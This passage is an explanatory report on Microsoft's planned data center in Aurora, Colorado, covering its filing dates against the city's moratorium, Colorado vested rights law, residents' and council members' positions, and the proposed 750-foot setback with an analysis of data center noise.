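At about the same time, on 9 March 2022, the Planning and Zoning Commission voted 6–0 to amend the master plan for 716 acres there known as the Fulenwider property, according to the City of Aurora's *Summary of Planning and Zoning Commission Votes* (2022). The amendment moved a planned street and redrew the plan's internal boundaries to fit a data center next to 56th Avenue, east of E-470. City staff noted that the existing zoning already allowed a data center.

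Staff usually approve master plan amendments. This one went to the commission because the applicant wanted exceptions to the city's fencing standards, including permission to put security fencing beside an open space corridor. The commission's chairman said he was happy the data center would come to Aurora.

The data center in the city's record was almost certainly Microsoft's. The record doesn't name the company, but the location, seller and date all match Microsoft's purchase.

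### One building or a campus

On 29 November, The Denver Focal described the project as a data center of about 385,000 square feet. Eight days later, Focal News, the same outlet, gave its size as 1.5 million square feet, "according to plans submitted to the city." Neither article explains the difference.

The smaller figure is probably for one building and the larger one for the whole campus. Four buildings of 385,000 square feet would total 1.54 million. At 385,000 square feet, one building would also be an ordinary size, since Vantage's two Trident buildings would have averaged about 430,000. Microsoft would hardly need 260 acres for a single building that would cover about nine acres if it had one floor.

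Microsoft plans a similar campus in Rome, Georgia. In October 2026 it filed for state review of three buildings there, totaling 1,659,000 square feet on 349 acres, according to Baxtel.

Microsoft may instead have enlarged the Aurora project when it revised its application on 20 November. The Denver Focal still reported the smaller figure nine days later, but it may have taken that figure from the October version. The site plan should settle the question. The public can open project documents and submit comments through the City of Aurora's online list of active development applications.

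The two articles and Baxtel's entry don't say how much power the data center would use, how Microsoft would cool it or how many backup generators it would have. Cleanview's *Microsoft Aurora Data Center*, an entry in another online directory, lists little more than the acreage and the county, Adams.

Microsoft plans 422 megawatts for its Georgia campus, or about 250 megawatts per million square feet. At the same ratio, a 385,000-square-foot building in Aurora would need about 100 megawatts, and a 1.5-million-square-foot campus would need about 380, more than twice the capacity of the QTS campus. These are rough estimates, and the true figures could be quite different because the power a building needs depends heavily on the computers inside it.

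The cooling is easier to guess. Because of Aurora's water review, Microsoft will presumably use a closed-loop system or something similar.

### The filing dates

Microsoft's filings overlapped with the last two months of the council's debate.

| Date in 2026 | Microsoft's project | The pause |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | No application yet | Council rejects a pause |
| October, day unclear | Microsoft files its application and a subdivision plat | Coffman seeks a pause from 5 October; council rejects one on 26 October |
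| 9 November | Application on file | Another attempt fails |
| 18 November | Application on file | Sentinel Colorado reports that a new pause is heading for a vote |
| Friday 20 November | Microsoft revises the application | Vote three days away |
| Monday 23 November | Processing start date | Council passes the pause that evening |

The Denver Focal doesn't say what type of application Microsoft filed. It was probably a site plan, since the reported square footage describes a building and a plat only divides land. Dan Bergander of Join Unite also referred to the company's "site plan" when he asked for a simpler version of it.

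### Whether Microsoft rushed to beat the pause

Microsoft filed its application between three and eight weeks before the vote. Only the processing start date came within hours of the vote, so the Denver Focal's headline that the application "slips in hours before" it is misleading.

The city, not Microsoft, set the processing start date in a letter. Microsoft submitted its revision on a Friday, and the city started the review cycle on the next working day, a Monday. Aurora's council had also held its earlier votes on the pause on Mondays, so the start of a review cycle could easily coincide with a vote. Nothing in The Denver Focal's account suggests that staff chose the date to help Microsoft.

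The charge is stronger if it concerns October. With 260 acres in the city and plans for a data center, Microsoft had every reason to follow the debate over a pause. It had also held the land since 2022 without, as far as the reports show, applying to build on it, and then filed in the month when a pause became more likely.

Microsoft must have started work on the project well before October. Preparing a site plan for a building this size usually takes months of engineering. Aurora also directs applicants to a pre-application process with its Office of Development Assistance, so the company had probably met with city staff before it filed. Microsoft may have finished the application sooner because of the debate, but it didn't start the project in response.

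The exact filing date would help show whether Microsoft was reacting to a possible pause. If it filed on 1 or 2 October, Coffman had not yet called for stopping Trident. If it filed after 15 October, when he called a special meeting on a pause, the filing would look more like a reaction. A filing in the last days of the month would have come just after the council rejected a pause, when the company had less reason to hurry.

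The timing of the revision is harder to interpret. By 20 November, Sentinel Colorado had already reported the coming vote. Developers routinely revise applications after staff comment on them, and if that happened here, the timing means little. But if the October application was missing essential parts, the revision may have saved the project only a weekend before the vote.

### Which date counts

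Colorado's vested rights law goes by the date the developer submitted a substantially complete application, not the date the city started processing it. The processing date could matter if the council exempted only projects already in processing from the pause, but state law would still protect an application submitted earlier.

If the October application was substantially complete, its filing date counts and the pause came too late to stop it. If Microsoft didn't complete it until 20 November, that date probably counts instead, and the pause still came too late. The pause could apply only if the application was still substantially incomplete on the evening of 23 November, or if it wasn't the kind of plan the law protects.

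The choice between October and 20 November therefore makes little practical difference. It would matter if the council had adopted a data center rule between the two dates, but both attempts at a pause in that period failed. The one possible exception is the ban on evaporative cooling that the council ordered in August, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora City Council rejects data center moratorium*. It's unclear when the final version passed, but the ban would add little to the city's water review.

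#### Whether the October application was complete

The planning director has ten days to tell an applicant whether its application is complete, so Microsoft should have known by about 10 November, even if it filed on the last day of October.

The review cycle that began on 23 November could be the first full review or a later one. The city may have accepted the application in October, reviewed it and sent comments, which Microsoft answered in its revision. In that case, the November cycle would be at least the second. Or the city may have found the application incomplete and begun its first full review only after Microsoft supplied the missing parts on 20 November. An early October filing would have left enough time for a round of comments, while a late October filing makes it more likely that the application was incomplete.

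The city should have mailed notices within ten days of receiving the application, but members of Join Unite apparently heard about Microsoft's application only around the time of the pause. This is weak evidence that the city did not treat the application as complete in October. They may not have been entitled to a letter, because Join Unite may not be a registered neighborhood group or may be more than a mile away.

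The city's letter on completeness, if it sent one, would be the best evidence, but staff could have considered the application complete without one.

#### Whether Microsoft could claim an earlier date

Under Colorado law, a project is governed by the rules in effect at its first-stage application. Microsoft could argue that this first stage was the 2022 master plan amendment, which the commission approved specifically to fit a data center. If that argument succeeded, rules the city adopted between 2022 and October 2026 might not apply, including the water framework it put into code in 2025.

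The argument has weaknesses. The 2022 applicant was a metropolitan district, a local body that finances roads and utilities, and the amendment seems to have dealt more with streets, boundaries and fences than with a particular building. Any vested right from the approval itself would normally have expired after three years, in 2025. Microsoft has little reason to make this argument unless the city rejects its October date.

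### Whether later buildings are protected

Colorado law protects only the plan the developer submitted, so the size of the application matters legally as well as to the neighbors.

If the October application covers a 1.5-million-square-foot campus and makes each building's use and size reasonably clear, Microsoft could probably build all of it under the old rules once the city approved the application. If it covers only one 385,000-square-foot building, any others would need their own site plans. Microsoft couldn't file those during the pause unless the council exempted them, and afterwards they would have to meet any setbacks and noise limits the council had adopted.

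The subdivision plat probably wouldn't fill this gap, even if it divides all 260 acres into lots. The 2022 master plan at least identifies a data center as the intended use, though Microsoft would need to show that the plan also describes the size of the later buildings.

If Microsoft did enlarge the project on 20 November, the city could argue that the added buildings were a new application, but this wouldn't help the city much because the revision also came before the pause. An enlargement after 23 November would be riskier for the company. A small correction in response to staff comments should keep the original date, but adding a building could give the city grounds to apply the new rules to it.

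New rules can still apply to the filed project if Microsoft agrees to them. The company might accept a larger buffer or quieter equipment in return for less opposition, even if the city couldn't require either. The city could also try to use the law's narrow exception for immediate dangers to public health and safety.

### What "moving forward" meant

Microsoft's application was still in review when Harford reported on 1 December that the company was moving forward. The current review cycle had begun eight days earlier, and Microsoft still needed several approvals before it could build.

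| Approval | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Site plan | Planning director, or the Planning and Zoning Commission if the director refers it | In review |
| Subdivision plat | Planning director | Filed in October |
| Conditional use, if the zoning requires it | Planning and Zoning Commission, after a hearing | Unclear whether Microsoft needs it |
| Water review | Aurora Water | Unclear |
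| Construction drawings and drainage plans | City staff | Still to come |
| Building permit | City staff | Still to come |
| Certificate of occupancy | City staff | Only after construction |

The site plan is the most important of these, because Aurora requires one for any project that involves putting up buildings.

#### Whether there will be a public hearing

The site plan would get a hearing only if the planning director referred it to the commission. Microsoft's project seems large enough, and close enough to homes, to justify a referral. At one meeting in November 2022, the commission voted on three site plans, two of which asked for exceptions to the code, according to another City of Aurora *Summary of Planning and Zoning Commission Votes* (2022). The council then had 19 days to call up each decision for review.

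The zoning could also require a hearing. The Fulenwider property includes land in the Airport District and the Mixed-Use Airport district. Staff wrote in March 2022 that data centers were permitted in both. In November 2022, however, the commission recommended a citywide change to the code's text on data centers and sent it to the council. The summary doesn't describe the change. The current code requires conditional approval for data centers in two districts. If Mixed-Use Airport is one of them and Microsoft's buildings would stand on that land, the commission would have to hold a hearing. Otherwise, Microsoft might need only the director's approval.

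A hearing would let residents speak, but it wouldn't make the new rules apply to the decision. If the council called up the case, it couldn't reject the site plan only because most members now want data centers farther from homes.

### Whether Microsoft might move

Microsoft has not explained its plans or timing in these reports. It didn't respond to a request for comment before The Denver Focal's 29 November article, and Focal News wrote on 7 December that the company had not responded either. It's therefore unclear whether Microsoft is considering another site, as Wiles hopes.

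Microsoft has dropped a data center site after local opposition before. In 2025, it withdrew its application for 244 acres in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents and elected officials objected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft cancels Wisconsin data center after community pushback*. The company cited community feedback. It kept looking for land elsewhere in Caledonia or the surrounding county, and its largest Wisconsin project continued.

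The sites are similar in size, and Wiles wants much the same outcome in Aurora. But Microsoft was in a weaker position in Caledonia. It withdrew before a zoning vote that it would probably have lost, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Halts Wisconsin Data Center Project After Local Pushback*. That article wrongly places the site in Mount Pleasant, so its account of the vote may also be unreliable.

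Aurora changed the master plan in 2022 to accommodate a data center, and Microsoft doesn't appear to need a rezoning vote. If Microsoft left, it would give up an application that the pause can't easily stop, and it would need new land and an exemption to file again in the city before October 2027. Vantage, which also had an application under review, left its site only after months of organized opposition.

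Microsoft could also move the buildings within its own land. A one-story building of 385,000 square feet would take up less than 4% of the 260 acres, so there may be room to put it farther from homes. Staying on the same land would give Microsoft a better chance of keeping its October filing date than moving elsewhere would. A full campus would leave less room to move buildings, especially once Microsoft added roads, electrical equipment and drainage.

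## What residents, council members and companies want

In August 2026, every member of the Aurora council voted for at least one of two resolutions calling for new data center rules. Since then the two sides have argued mostly about how strict the rules should be, whether companies could keep applying while the city wrote them, and what to do about projects already under review.

### Residents

Gary Zimmerman, who spent months opposing Trident with his neighbors, wants data centers far from homes and hospitals. He told Focal News that he uses AI himself and isn't against data centers in principle. He agrees that they need equipment to limit pollution and noise but doesn't think it is enough. "Distance is what protects us," he said. Distance still helps when equipment breaks down or an operator neglects it. The city can also check a building's distance from homes before construction, whereas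 staff used to evaluate noise only after someone complained.

Zimmerman objects to Microsoft's site because it is "literally across the street" from land zoned for homes. He also said the entire area was zoned residential. That can't be true of Microsoft's own land, since city staff wrote in 2022 that the zoning there already allowed a data center. He may have meant the land around it.

Other residents felt the city had let them down. The speaker who warned council members in September about betrayal in retirement seems to have meant that people had settled in the area without expecting a data center next door. The zoning rules were public, but few homebuyers check what a city allows on nearby empty land.

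Members of Join Unite, the residents' nonprofit, want Microsoft's plans explained in plain language. Only The Denver Focal gives the group's name, so the name may not be exact. Dan Bergander, a member, asked for a "Reader's Digest version" of the site plan that would also cover later phases. "Is this just the first building of five buildings?" he asked. The question is reasonable because published figures for the project range from 385,000 to 1.5 million square feet.

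Bergander wanted a commitment on this from "the zoning committee," presumably the Planning and Zoning Commission, which may never handle the site plan. A neighborhood meeting might get answers sooner, though Microsoft might still say little about later phases.

Tara Miller, another member, wants the state to regulate data centers. She said the current approach, "city by city, plot of land by plot of land," wasn't working. Her experience supports this, since she and her neighbors had barely finished with Trident when they learned about Microsoft. Statewide rules could also stop developers from moving to whichever city has the weakest limits. But they might not be strict, since one of the state bills that failed in 2026 had industry backing.

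Some residents have concerns that building data centers farther from homes wouldn't address. Arvin Martinez told Denver7 in August that a new facility would take "what little water we have" and that people already had trouble paying their electricity bills. Paige Dayton, who is 20, went to Wiles's listening session because she worried about AI taking jobs from people her age. "If these weren't being built, then AI couldn't expand," she said of data centers, according to Axios.

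The Center Square reported in August that some residents were calling for an outright ban on data centers and rejecting closed-loop cooling as a compromise. Others were more open to building. Makenna Green told Denver7 that she preferred "educated building" to a rush, because people learn more about data centers as companies build them.

A local reader defended data centers in a comment under Sentinel Colorado's August report, writing that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use more water per square foot than a data center with closed-loop cooling. The reader gave no source, and one online comment is weak evidence of wider opinion. Public commenters at the August meeting supported Wiles's broader rules, the newspaper wrote.

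### Wiles and her allies

Wiles wanted the city to write its rules before more companies applied. She described her August resolution as "an ask to get things right before we get too far down the road." She also called it pro-community and said it would encourage responsible businesses.

Colorado's vested rights law strengthens her argument, because companies that apply during the debate can generally avoid the rules that result from it. Microsoft, for example, will probably avoid any new setback requirement.

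She told The Center Square that she strongly supported larger setbacks from neighborhoods and public reporting of energy and water use. She would also support requiring a cost-benefit analysis for a proposed data center. On whether the city should make developers use renewable or carbon-free power, or leave energy to Xcel and state regulators, she wanted "a combination of both." The city might be able to require reports on energy use, but it has no authority over how Xcel generates power.

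Wiles argued that Aurora has plenty of industrial and warehouse land, so companies don't need to build beside neighborhoods. If she's right, a setback would cost the city little revenue, because developers could build elsewhere in Aurora. But a data center also needs a large power supply and a site big enough for its buildings, and not every industrial lot has both. Industrial areas and neighborhoods also aren't always separate. Microsoft's land borders an industrial park and, according to Zimmerman, sits across the street from land zoned for homes.

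Wiles still hopes to reach an agreement with Microsoft on a site farther from Windler. "It feels like history is repeating itself," she told Focal News. She said "we're all in agreement" that Microsoft should move. It's unclear whom she meant by "we", and the article doesn't quote any other council member.

Coombs, Horton, Jackson and Medina voted with Wiles in August, but that month's reports contain no quotes explaining why. Coffman joined them in supporting the pause in October, though he also wanted to stop Trident itself. He had shown some sympathy for residents in August, when he voted against Wiles but closed the meeting by reminding members that the public had to be involved in these decisions.

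### Gardner and others who resisted a pause

Gardner wanted the city to write rules for particular problems while it kept accepting applications. Andrews, Bergan, Hancock and Lawson also voted against Wiles's pause. Their reasons are harder to establish than Wiles's because she was the only council member who responded to The Center Square's interview request, and Sentinel Colorado mostly summarized what the opponents said.

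Opponents of the pause mainly cited city revenue and the risk of driving businesses away. Some said data centers contribute significantly to that revenue, and Batchelor put the total at more than $24 million, though the period isn't given in the newspaper. The concern about driving businesses away was reasonable for a pause with no end date.

Another argument for Gardner's approach is that a pause stops good projects as well as bad ones. A data center with closed-loop cooling on remote industrial land would have to wait as long as one beside a subdivision, while narrow rules would block only the second.

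City staff partly supported this view, although Axios doesn't report them opposing a pause. At Wiles's listening session, Batchelor and Marshall Brown, the general manager of Aurora Water, pointed to the city's existing limits on location and evaporative cooling. If those limits already prevented some of the worst outcomes, stopping all new applications was less urgent.

Fairness to investors may also have mattered, since Gardner's resolution exempted companies that had already spent money under the old rules. But the August reports don't quote any opponent making this argument.

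Gardner's approach had mixed results. Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora bans evaporative cooling at future data centers* (2026) reports that by mid-September the council had banned evaporative cooling at future data centers but was still divided over setbacks from homes. If that vote was final, the ban should apply to Microsoft, which filed a few weeks later, but the ban added little to the city's water review. The setbacks would have changed much more, but they were not in place when Microsoft filed.

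Opponents of a pause could reply that members disagreed about the distance itself, which a pause wouldn't have settled. They could also point to Trident, since Vantage was looking for another site by 22 October, a month before the pause passed. But the company was under pressure from residents and from a mayor who wanted to stop its project, so this doesn't show that rules alone would have been enough.

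### What the companies have said

#### Vantage

Vantage's October request covered both new rules and a pause, which suggests it wanted to build under the old rules at its new site too. A delay would have made it easier for the company to leave Windler, but people living near the new site would have had no more protection than Windler did.

Vantage has said little publicly about why Trident was worth building or why it chose that land. Neither Vantage nor Microsoft responded to Focal News in December.

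#### What Microsoft promises elsewhere

Microsoft has been more open in Cheyenne, Wyoming, about 100 miles north of Aurora, where it has run data centers since 2012. In April 2026, it announced that it intended to buy about 3,200 acres there and listed what the city could expect in return (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's *Cheyenne datacenter expansion update* (2026) links the project to two broader company policies, the Datacenter Community Pledge and Community-First Infrastructure. These documents are a fair guide to what Microsoft might offer Aurora, but they don't commit the company to anything there.

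Microsoft's main promise is that its data centers won't raise electricity prices. To keep prices from rising in Cheyenne, it developed a tariff, or set of prices and terms for utility customers, with Black Hills Energy. Under the tariff, Microsoft must pay directly for the power it needs and any upgrades to the utility's equipment. Microsoft also promises to match each kilowatt-hour it uses from fossil fuels with one it buys from carbon-free sources. The Cheyenne tariff wouldn't apply in Aurora because Xcel supplies the city's power. Similar protection there would depend on Xcel's terms and state regulators.

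Microsoft promises to use as little water as possible and to replenish more than it uses. Its existing Wyoming data centers use evaporative cooling for less than 10% of the year. Aurora would probably not allow that design, but Microsoft says some of its newest data centers need no more cooling water after the first fill. Replenishing water would help Aurora less than a low-water design, because a replenishment project elsewhere in a river basin wouldn't necessarily add to the city's supply.

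Microsoft also expects the Cheyenne expansion to employ thousands of skilled workers during construction and hundreds of people permanently. It already has more than 320 full-time employees there, and a training academy it runs with the local community college has taught over 1,000 students. It says its data centers added more than $11 million to the county's tax base in 2025. It has committed over $68 million to roads, sewers, pump stations and other infrastructure outside its sites.

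These promises from Microsoft address concerns close to Martinez's about water and electricity bills, but neither Cheyenne document mentions Zimmerman's concerns, which are noise and a minimum distance from homes.

Microsoft has also done in Cheyenne roughly what Bergander wants in Aurora. On 28 May, about six weeks after announcing the expansion, it held a three-hour session where residents could ask questions and look at boards about the design, water use and energy plans, and it later posted the boards online. A similar session in Aurora would cost Microsoft very little.

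If Microsoft makes promises in Aurora, residents will want to know who can enforce them. A company can drop a pledge made in a press release much more easily than a condition in a city approval or a signed development agreement.

#### Xcel, labor and business groups

Xcel representative Nathan Steele said data centers "do not raise your (electricity) rates" and "pay their own way" (Harford, 2026, *Arapahoe County leaders tour data centers amid community pushback, regulations*). Xcel sells power to data centers, so it has an interest in saying this. Another Xcel official, Andrew Holder, was more cautious after the August vote, telling Denver7 that the company was listening to communities and supporting its local government partners.

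The August reports by Sentinel Colorado, Denver7 and The Center Square don't quote any labor union or business association. Construction unions often support data centers because of the jobs, and business groups often oppose pauses, but it's unclear whether any took a position in Aurora.

### What they agree on

The sides are closest to agreement on cooling water. Both August resolutions restricted water use, the council then voted for the ban on evaporative cooling, and Microsoft says it has designs that would comply. People who want a complete ban on data centers still object, as do those who oppose any additional water use during a drought.

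Agreement on setbacks was weaker. Both resolutions called for them, but by September the council was divided over what they should be.

Moving Microsoft's project to another site in Aurora might satisfy the most people. Wiles and Zimmerman want it farther from homes, and a move within the city would keep the revenue that opponents of a pause cared about. But Microsoft would have to give up its filed application, and people near the new site could also object.

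### What they still dispute

| Question | Residents | Wiles | Gardner | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should applications stop while the city writes rules? | Many say yes, and some want a permanent ban | Yes | No, as of August | Vantage asked for a delay |
| Should new rules apply to projects already under review? | Zimmerman says Microsoft's site is wrong regardless | Her August pause covered only new applications | No, under his August resolution | No stated position |
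| How far from homes is far enough? | Zimmerman wants a long distance but gives no figure | At least 750 feet, with extra review up to half a mile | His August resolution gives no figure | No stated position |
| Do the benefits justify the water and power? | Many doubt it | Supports a cost-benefit analysis | His side cited revenue | Xcel says data centers pay their own way |

#### Projects already under review

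The case for applying new rules to a project already filed is that neighbors will hear the same noise whether the company applied in October or December, and they may live with the building for decades. Microsoft also had some warning, because the council had asked for setbacks two months before the company filed. The case against is that a company can't design a building around a setback that the council hasn't decided yet.

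Coffman was the only member on record as willing to risk a lawsuit to stop a filed project, in his case Trident. It's unclear whether he would do the same with Microsoft. Under state law, the outcome depends mostly on what the city can persuade Microsoft to accept, and Wiles has approached it that way.

#### Distance

Wiles and Zimmerman both want more distance, but he may want more than she does. She called the 750-foot proposal "a good compromise" and hoped Microsoft would move "a little bit" farther away. He wants data centers far enough away that children aren't exposed to their noise or pollution.

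A short setback would leave many sites open, while a long one could rule out most of the land near Aurora's growing eastern neighborhoods. Council members who worry about driving businesses away could accept a short setback much more easily.

#### Benefits and costs

Opponents of a pause pointed to revenue for the whole city, while the residents who objected most strongly to data centers lived near the proposed sites. A data center might make their lives worse even if it left Aurora better off overall, so more city revenue is unlikely to persuade them.

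The cost-benefit analysis Wiles described to The Center Square would let the council weigh each data center's economic benefits against its demands on water, energy and infrastructure. Her description leaves out noise, one of Zimmerman's main concerns, and AI's effect on jobs, the reason Dayton came to the listening session.

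## How far data centers should be from homes

On 7 December 2026, the council voted unanimously to advance Wiles's setback for large data centers, according to The Denver Focal's *Aurora Council Advances 750-Foot Buffer Between Large Data Centers and Homes* (2026). The second and final vote is due on 21 December. If the rule passes then, it will take effect 30 days later, around 20 January 2027.

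### What the rule would do

| Distance from residentially zoned land | Large data center |
|---|---|
| Less than 750 feet | Not allowed |
| 750 feet to half a mile (2,640 feet) | Conditional use, with a public hearing and possible conditions |
| More than half a mile | Existing zoning rules apply |

The hearing requirement would affect much more land than the ban. A circle with a 750-foot radius covers about 41 acres, while one with a half-mile radius covers about 500. The city could also require quieter equipment or sound walls as a condition of approval in that wider area.

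The reports don't say how big a data center must be to count as large, or whether the city would measure the distance from the building, the outdoor equipment or the edge of the site. On a large site, the choice of starting point could change the distance by hundreds of feet.

In mid-September, the council was still divided over setbacks. Allowing projects between 750 feet and half a mile from homes may have won over members who would have opposed a half-mile ban, but some may have voted for the proposal only to keep it moving.

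The setback will have little effect while the pause lasts, unless the council lets Vantage apply for another site.

### Why it measures from zoned land

Much of eastern Aurora is still empty, so a rule that measured distance only from existing houses wouldn't cover neighborhoods that builders haven't started. Wiles told Focal News that under such a rule, a company could build a data center and a homebuilder could then put houses much closer to it. Measuring from zoned land also lets a company know in advance where it can build.

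Even so, the setback as reported wouldn't stop new homes from being built beside a data center if the council later rezoned the land for housing. It might also not cover homes in mixed-use districts, depending on which districts the city counts as residential. Tucson, Arizona, drafted a broader rule. Its *Draft Redline Code Amendment Large-Scale Data Centers* would require a half-mile setback from listed residential zones and from existing homes and schools.

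### Whether it can apply to Microsoft

Under Colorado's vested rights law, the setback almost certainly can't apply to the buildings in Microsoft's filed application. It could apply only to any buildings left out of that application.

Microsoft could still choose to follow it. If its 260 acres were a square, each side would be about 3,400 feet long. The company could then keep its buildings 750 feet from homes across the street on one side, but keeping them half a mile away would leave a strip only about 700 feet deep to build on.

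### What makes the noise

Most of the constant noise comes from the fans and chillers that move heat from the servers outdoors day and night. Closed-loop cooling saves water but usually still needs outdoor fans. Transformers add a steady hum. Backup generators are louder but run only during tests and outages. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) also lists load banks, which draw power from a generator during a test.

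The frequency of a fan's tone in hertz, or cycles per second, is the number of blades multiplied by the revolutions per minute, divided by 60. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (Bray and Dominici, 2026) gives the example of a six-blade fan turning 1,180 times a minute, which produces a low tone at 118 hertz. North American transformers also make a low hum, at about 120 hertz.

Published decibel figures can mislead readers if they omit where the sound was measured. EESI, a nonprofit that informs policymakers about energy and the environment, gives 96 decibels for the combined noise of thousands of servers, which is the level inside a server room rather than in a neighbor's yard.

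### How much quieter half a mile is

Sound from a small source in the open spreads over a larger area as it travels. Each doubling of distance lowers the level by about 6 decibels. The general formula is:

Reduction in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(new distance ÷ old distance)

Half a mile is 3.52 times as far as 750 feet, so the noise drops by 20 × log₁₀(3.52), or about 11 decibels. If a machine's noise is 55 decibels at 750 feet, it would be about 44 at half a mile.

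People generally hear a 10-decibel drop as half as loud, according to Epsilon Associates' *Reference Sound Level Report* (2026). Gary Zimmerman told the council that moving equipment from 750 feet to half a mile away would cut the noise by roughly 11 decibels and make it sound half as loud, which is right for a small source. His figure supports a half-mile minimum, but the rule would allow some data centers closer than that.

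The first few hundred feet of distance reduce noise the most. Moving a machine from 200 to 750 feet away from a home, an extra 550 feet, lowers the sound by about 11 decibels. Lowering it by another 11 decibels requires moving the machine 1,890 feet farther.

### Where the simple rule fails

Close to a long row of fans, which a data center can have, sound falls by only about 3 decibels per doubling of distance, because a listener who steps back from the nearest fan is still about as close to many of the others. The ordinary rule applies once the listener is far away compared with the row's length. For someone facing the middle of a half-mile row, moving from 750 feet to half a mile away would lower the sound by about 9 decibels instead of 11.

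The amount of equipment matters more. Doubling the number of identical machines adds 3 decibels, and multiplying it by ten adds 10 decibels, which nearly cancels the noise reduction from moving the data center to half a mile from homes. If Microsoft builds 1.5 million square feet instead of 385,000 and increases the equipment in proportion, the noise could be about 6 decibels higher at the same distance.

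Low-frequency noise spreads out like other sound, but air absorbs very little of it, and it bends around walls and earth banks. House walls also block it poorly. Higher-pitched noise fades with distance, leaving a hum.

The hum can travel a long way. In *Site Visit Data and Observations*, the acoustician David Nelson (2025) reported detecting a pulsing tone near 30 hertz, just below the threshold of hearing, in a quiet neighborhood in Prince William County, Virginia. He thought the most likely source was a site with cooling towers a mile away, and wrote that the tone could become audible and annoying in other weather or with more machines running.

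Weather can also bend sound back toward the ground, which often makes industrial noise louder at night. A setback may therefore reduce noise less on a still night than on a windy afternoon.

Quieter equipment can also reduce noise substantially. Amazon replaced fans at a data center beside the Great Oak neighborhood in Prince William County and lowered the noise by about 10 decibels, nearly as much as moving from 750 feet to half a mile away would have. Residents estimated the cost at $30 million. Bray and Dominici estimate that the noisiest air-cooled equipment is 15 to 30 decibels louder at the source than the quietest alternatives, but nobody has confirmed this by comparing whole data centers.

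### Measurements near operating data centers

Bray and Dominici found no peer-reviewed study that measured noise at a named hyperscale site. They collected readings from 39 to more than 70 dB(A), a decibel scale that gives less weight to low frequencies because people hear them less well. Many of the readings came from residents' own meters or news reports, and people rarely measure quiet sites because nobody complains about them.

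| Data center | Position | Result | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Sydney | 1 meter from an enclosed generator | 75–77 dB(A) | Consultant hired by Microsoft |
| Microsoft, Sydney | 20–60 meters from a generator | 52–58 dB(A) | Same consultant |
| Amazon, Virginia | Near Great Oak, before new fans | About 58–65 dB(A) | Mostly residents and press |
| Amazon, Virginia | Near Great Oak, after new fans | About 48–55 dB(A) | Mostly residents and press |
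| Vantage, Sterling, Virginia | Residential property line | 51–53 dB(A) | County supervisor |
| DC Blox, Conyers, Georgia | About 250, 470 and 650 feet | Cooling inaudible, generators clearly audible | Consultant for a related project |

The Sydney generator shows why close-up readings are a poor way to predict noise at a home. From 76 decibels at one meter, the simple rule predicts about 50 at 20 meters and 40 at 60 meters, but the consultant measured at least 52 across that range. At one meter, a generator is too large to behave like a small source, and other equipment may have added to the sound.

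The Sterling readings were below the local limit of 55 dB(A), yet residents complained of a hum and vibration. The site runs gas turbines continuously for power, and E&E News' *One obstacle for Trump's AI power pledge* (2026) reports that people can hear them half a mile away. The turbine noise is more relevant to data centers with on-site power plants than to ordinary ones, which run generators only occasionally.

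#### A quiet site running at low load

Epsilon Associates placed calibrated meters near the Georgia data center for about 24 hours in June 2026. The site was using 120 kilowatts of a design capacity of about 2,600, or less than 5%, so its quiet cooling is little evidence of how loud a full hyperscale campus would be.

The generator test is more useful. Epsilon ran two diesel generators at full load for about half an hour. In the band around 63 hertz, the meters recorded 67 decibels at the nearest position, 69 at the middle one and 67 at the farthest. Under the simple rule, the level should have dropped by about 8 decibels over that distance. But nearby rock crushing may have raised the farther readings, so the test is only weak evidence that low frequencies travel better.

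#### Great Oak after the new fans

Nelson (2025), in *Great Oaks Sound Monitoring*, measured sound near homes at Great Oak with two meters at different locations over several days in April 2025. The dB(A) levels at the two locations were almost identical and followed the daily traffic pattern, so he attributed that sound mainly to traffic. One location had more low-frequency sound, which he thought came partly from the data center.

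He estimated that the data center added 2 to 4 decibels to the traffic noise at low frequencies. A constant 55-hertz tone averaged about 51 decibels outdoors, and he calculated that it would be about 39 indoors. The tone would probably be audible indoors and could be annoying, although he judged overall indoor levels tolerable.

Nelson couldn't separate the data center's noise from traffic noise with a single short measurement. Aurora would face the same difficulty near Microsoft's site, which is beside E-470 and close to the airport. Checking a noise limit may therefore take days of measurements, which supports Zimmerman's point that a minimum distance "costs Aurora nothing to enforce."

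### What happened in Aurora, Illinois

Dozens of complaints about existing data centers led Aurora, Illinois, to adopt its pause in 2025. According to The Voice, residents complained about emissions, noise during normal and emergency operation, and vibration when emergency equipment ran.

Neighbors of a CyrusOne data center described a constant hum. "You cannot only hear it, but you can feel it," one said in CBS News' *Aurora City Council to possibly place strict regulations on new data centers*. These accounts show that the noise bothered people, but not how loud it was.

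The rules adopted in March 2026 set distances for the noisiest equipment. According to the Daily Herald, rooftop chillers must be at least 1,500 feet from the lot lines of homes, schools and hospitals, and ground-level chillers and generators must be at least 1,000 feet away. Measuring from the equipment targets noise more precisely than measuring from the building, because a developer can put offices on the side facing homes and chillers on the other.

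Aurora, Illinois, also requires a sound study for new data centers, which the city verifies before it grants the final occupancy permit. A March draft of the rules included a week of baseline measurements (City of Aurora, 2026). Without a baseline, a later test can't easily show how much noise the data center added.

The City of Aurora's February proposal, *Zoning*, set noise thresholds of 59 dB(A) by day and 49 dB(A) at night, at the edge of the site, for data centers within 1,500 feet of homes. A data center that reached either threshold would have to provide monitoring records and an independent sound study. The final rules also have day and night limits, but it's unclear whether the numbers are the same.

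The proposal also called for another sound study whenever an operator added noisy equipment. Operators often fill their buildings gradually, so a site tested on opening day, years before it reaches full load, could be as quiet as the one in Georgia.

The proposal's figure of a 6-decibel reduction for every 50 feet is wrong as a general rule. It is about right between 50 and 100 feet, but between 750 feet and half a mile it would mean a reduction of more than 220 decibels instead of 11.

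Most of the new requirements don't apply to data centers already operating in the Illinois city, including the one that prompted the neighbors' complaints. Existing sites must still test their noise every year, monitor vibration continuously and run no more than two backup generators at once during tests.

### Limits on low-frequency noise and vibration

Aurora, Colorado, plans to consider limits on both, but the reports give no numbers. Colorado's noise law measures sound in dB(A), which can under-report data center hum by more than 10 decibels, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust* (2026). A data center could therefore meet a dB(A) limit and still keep someone awake.

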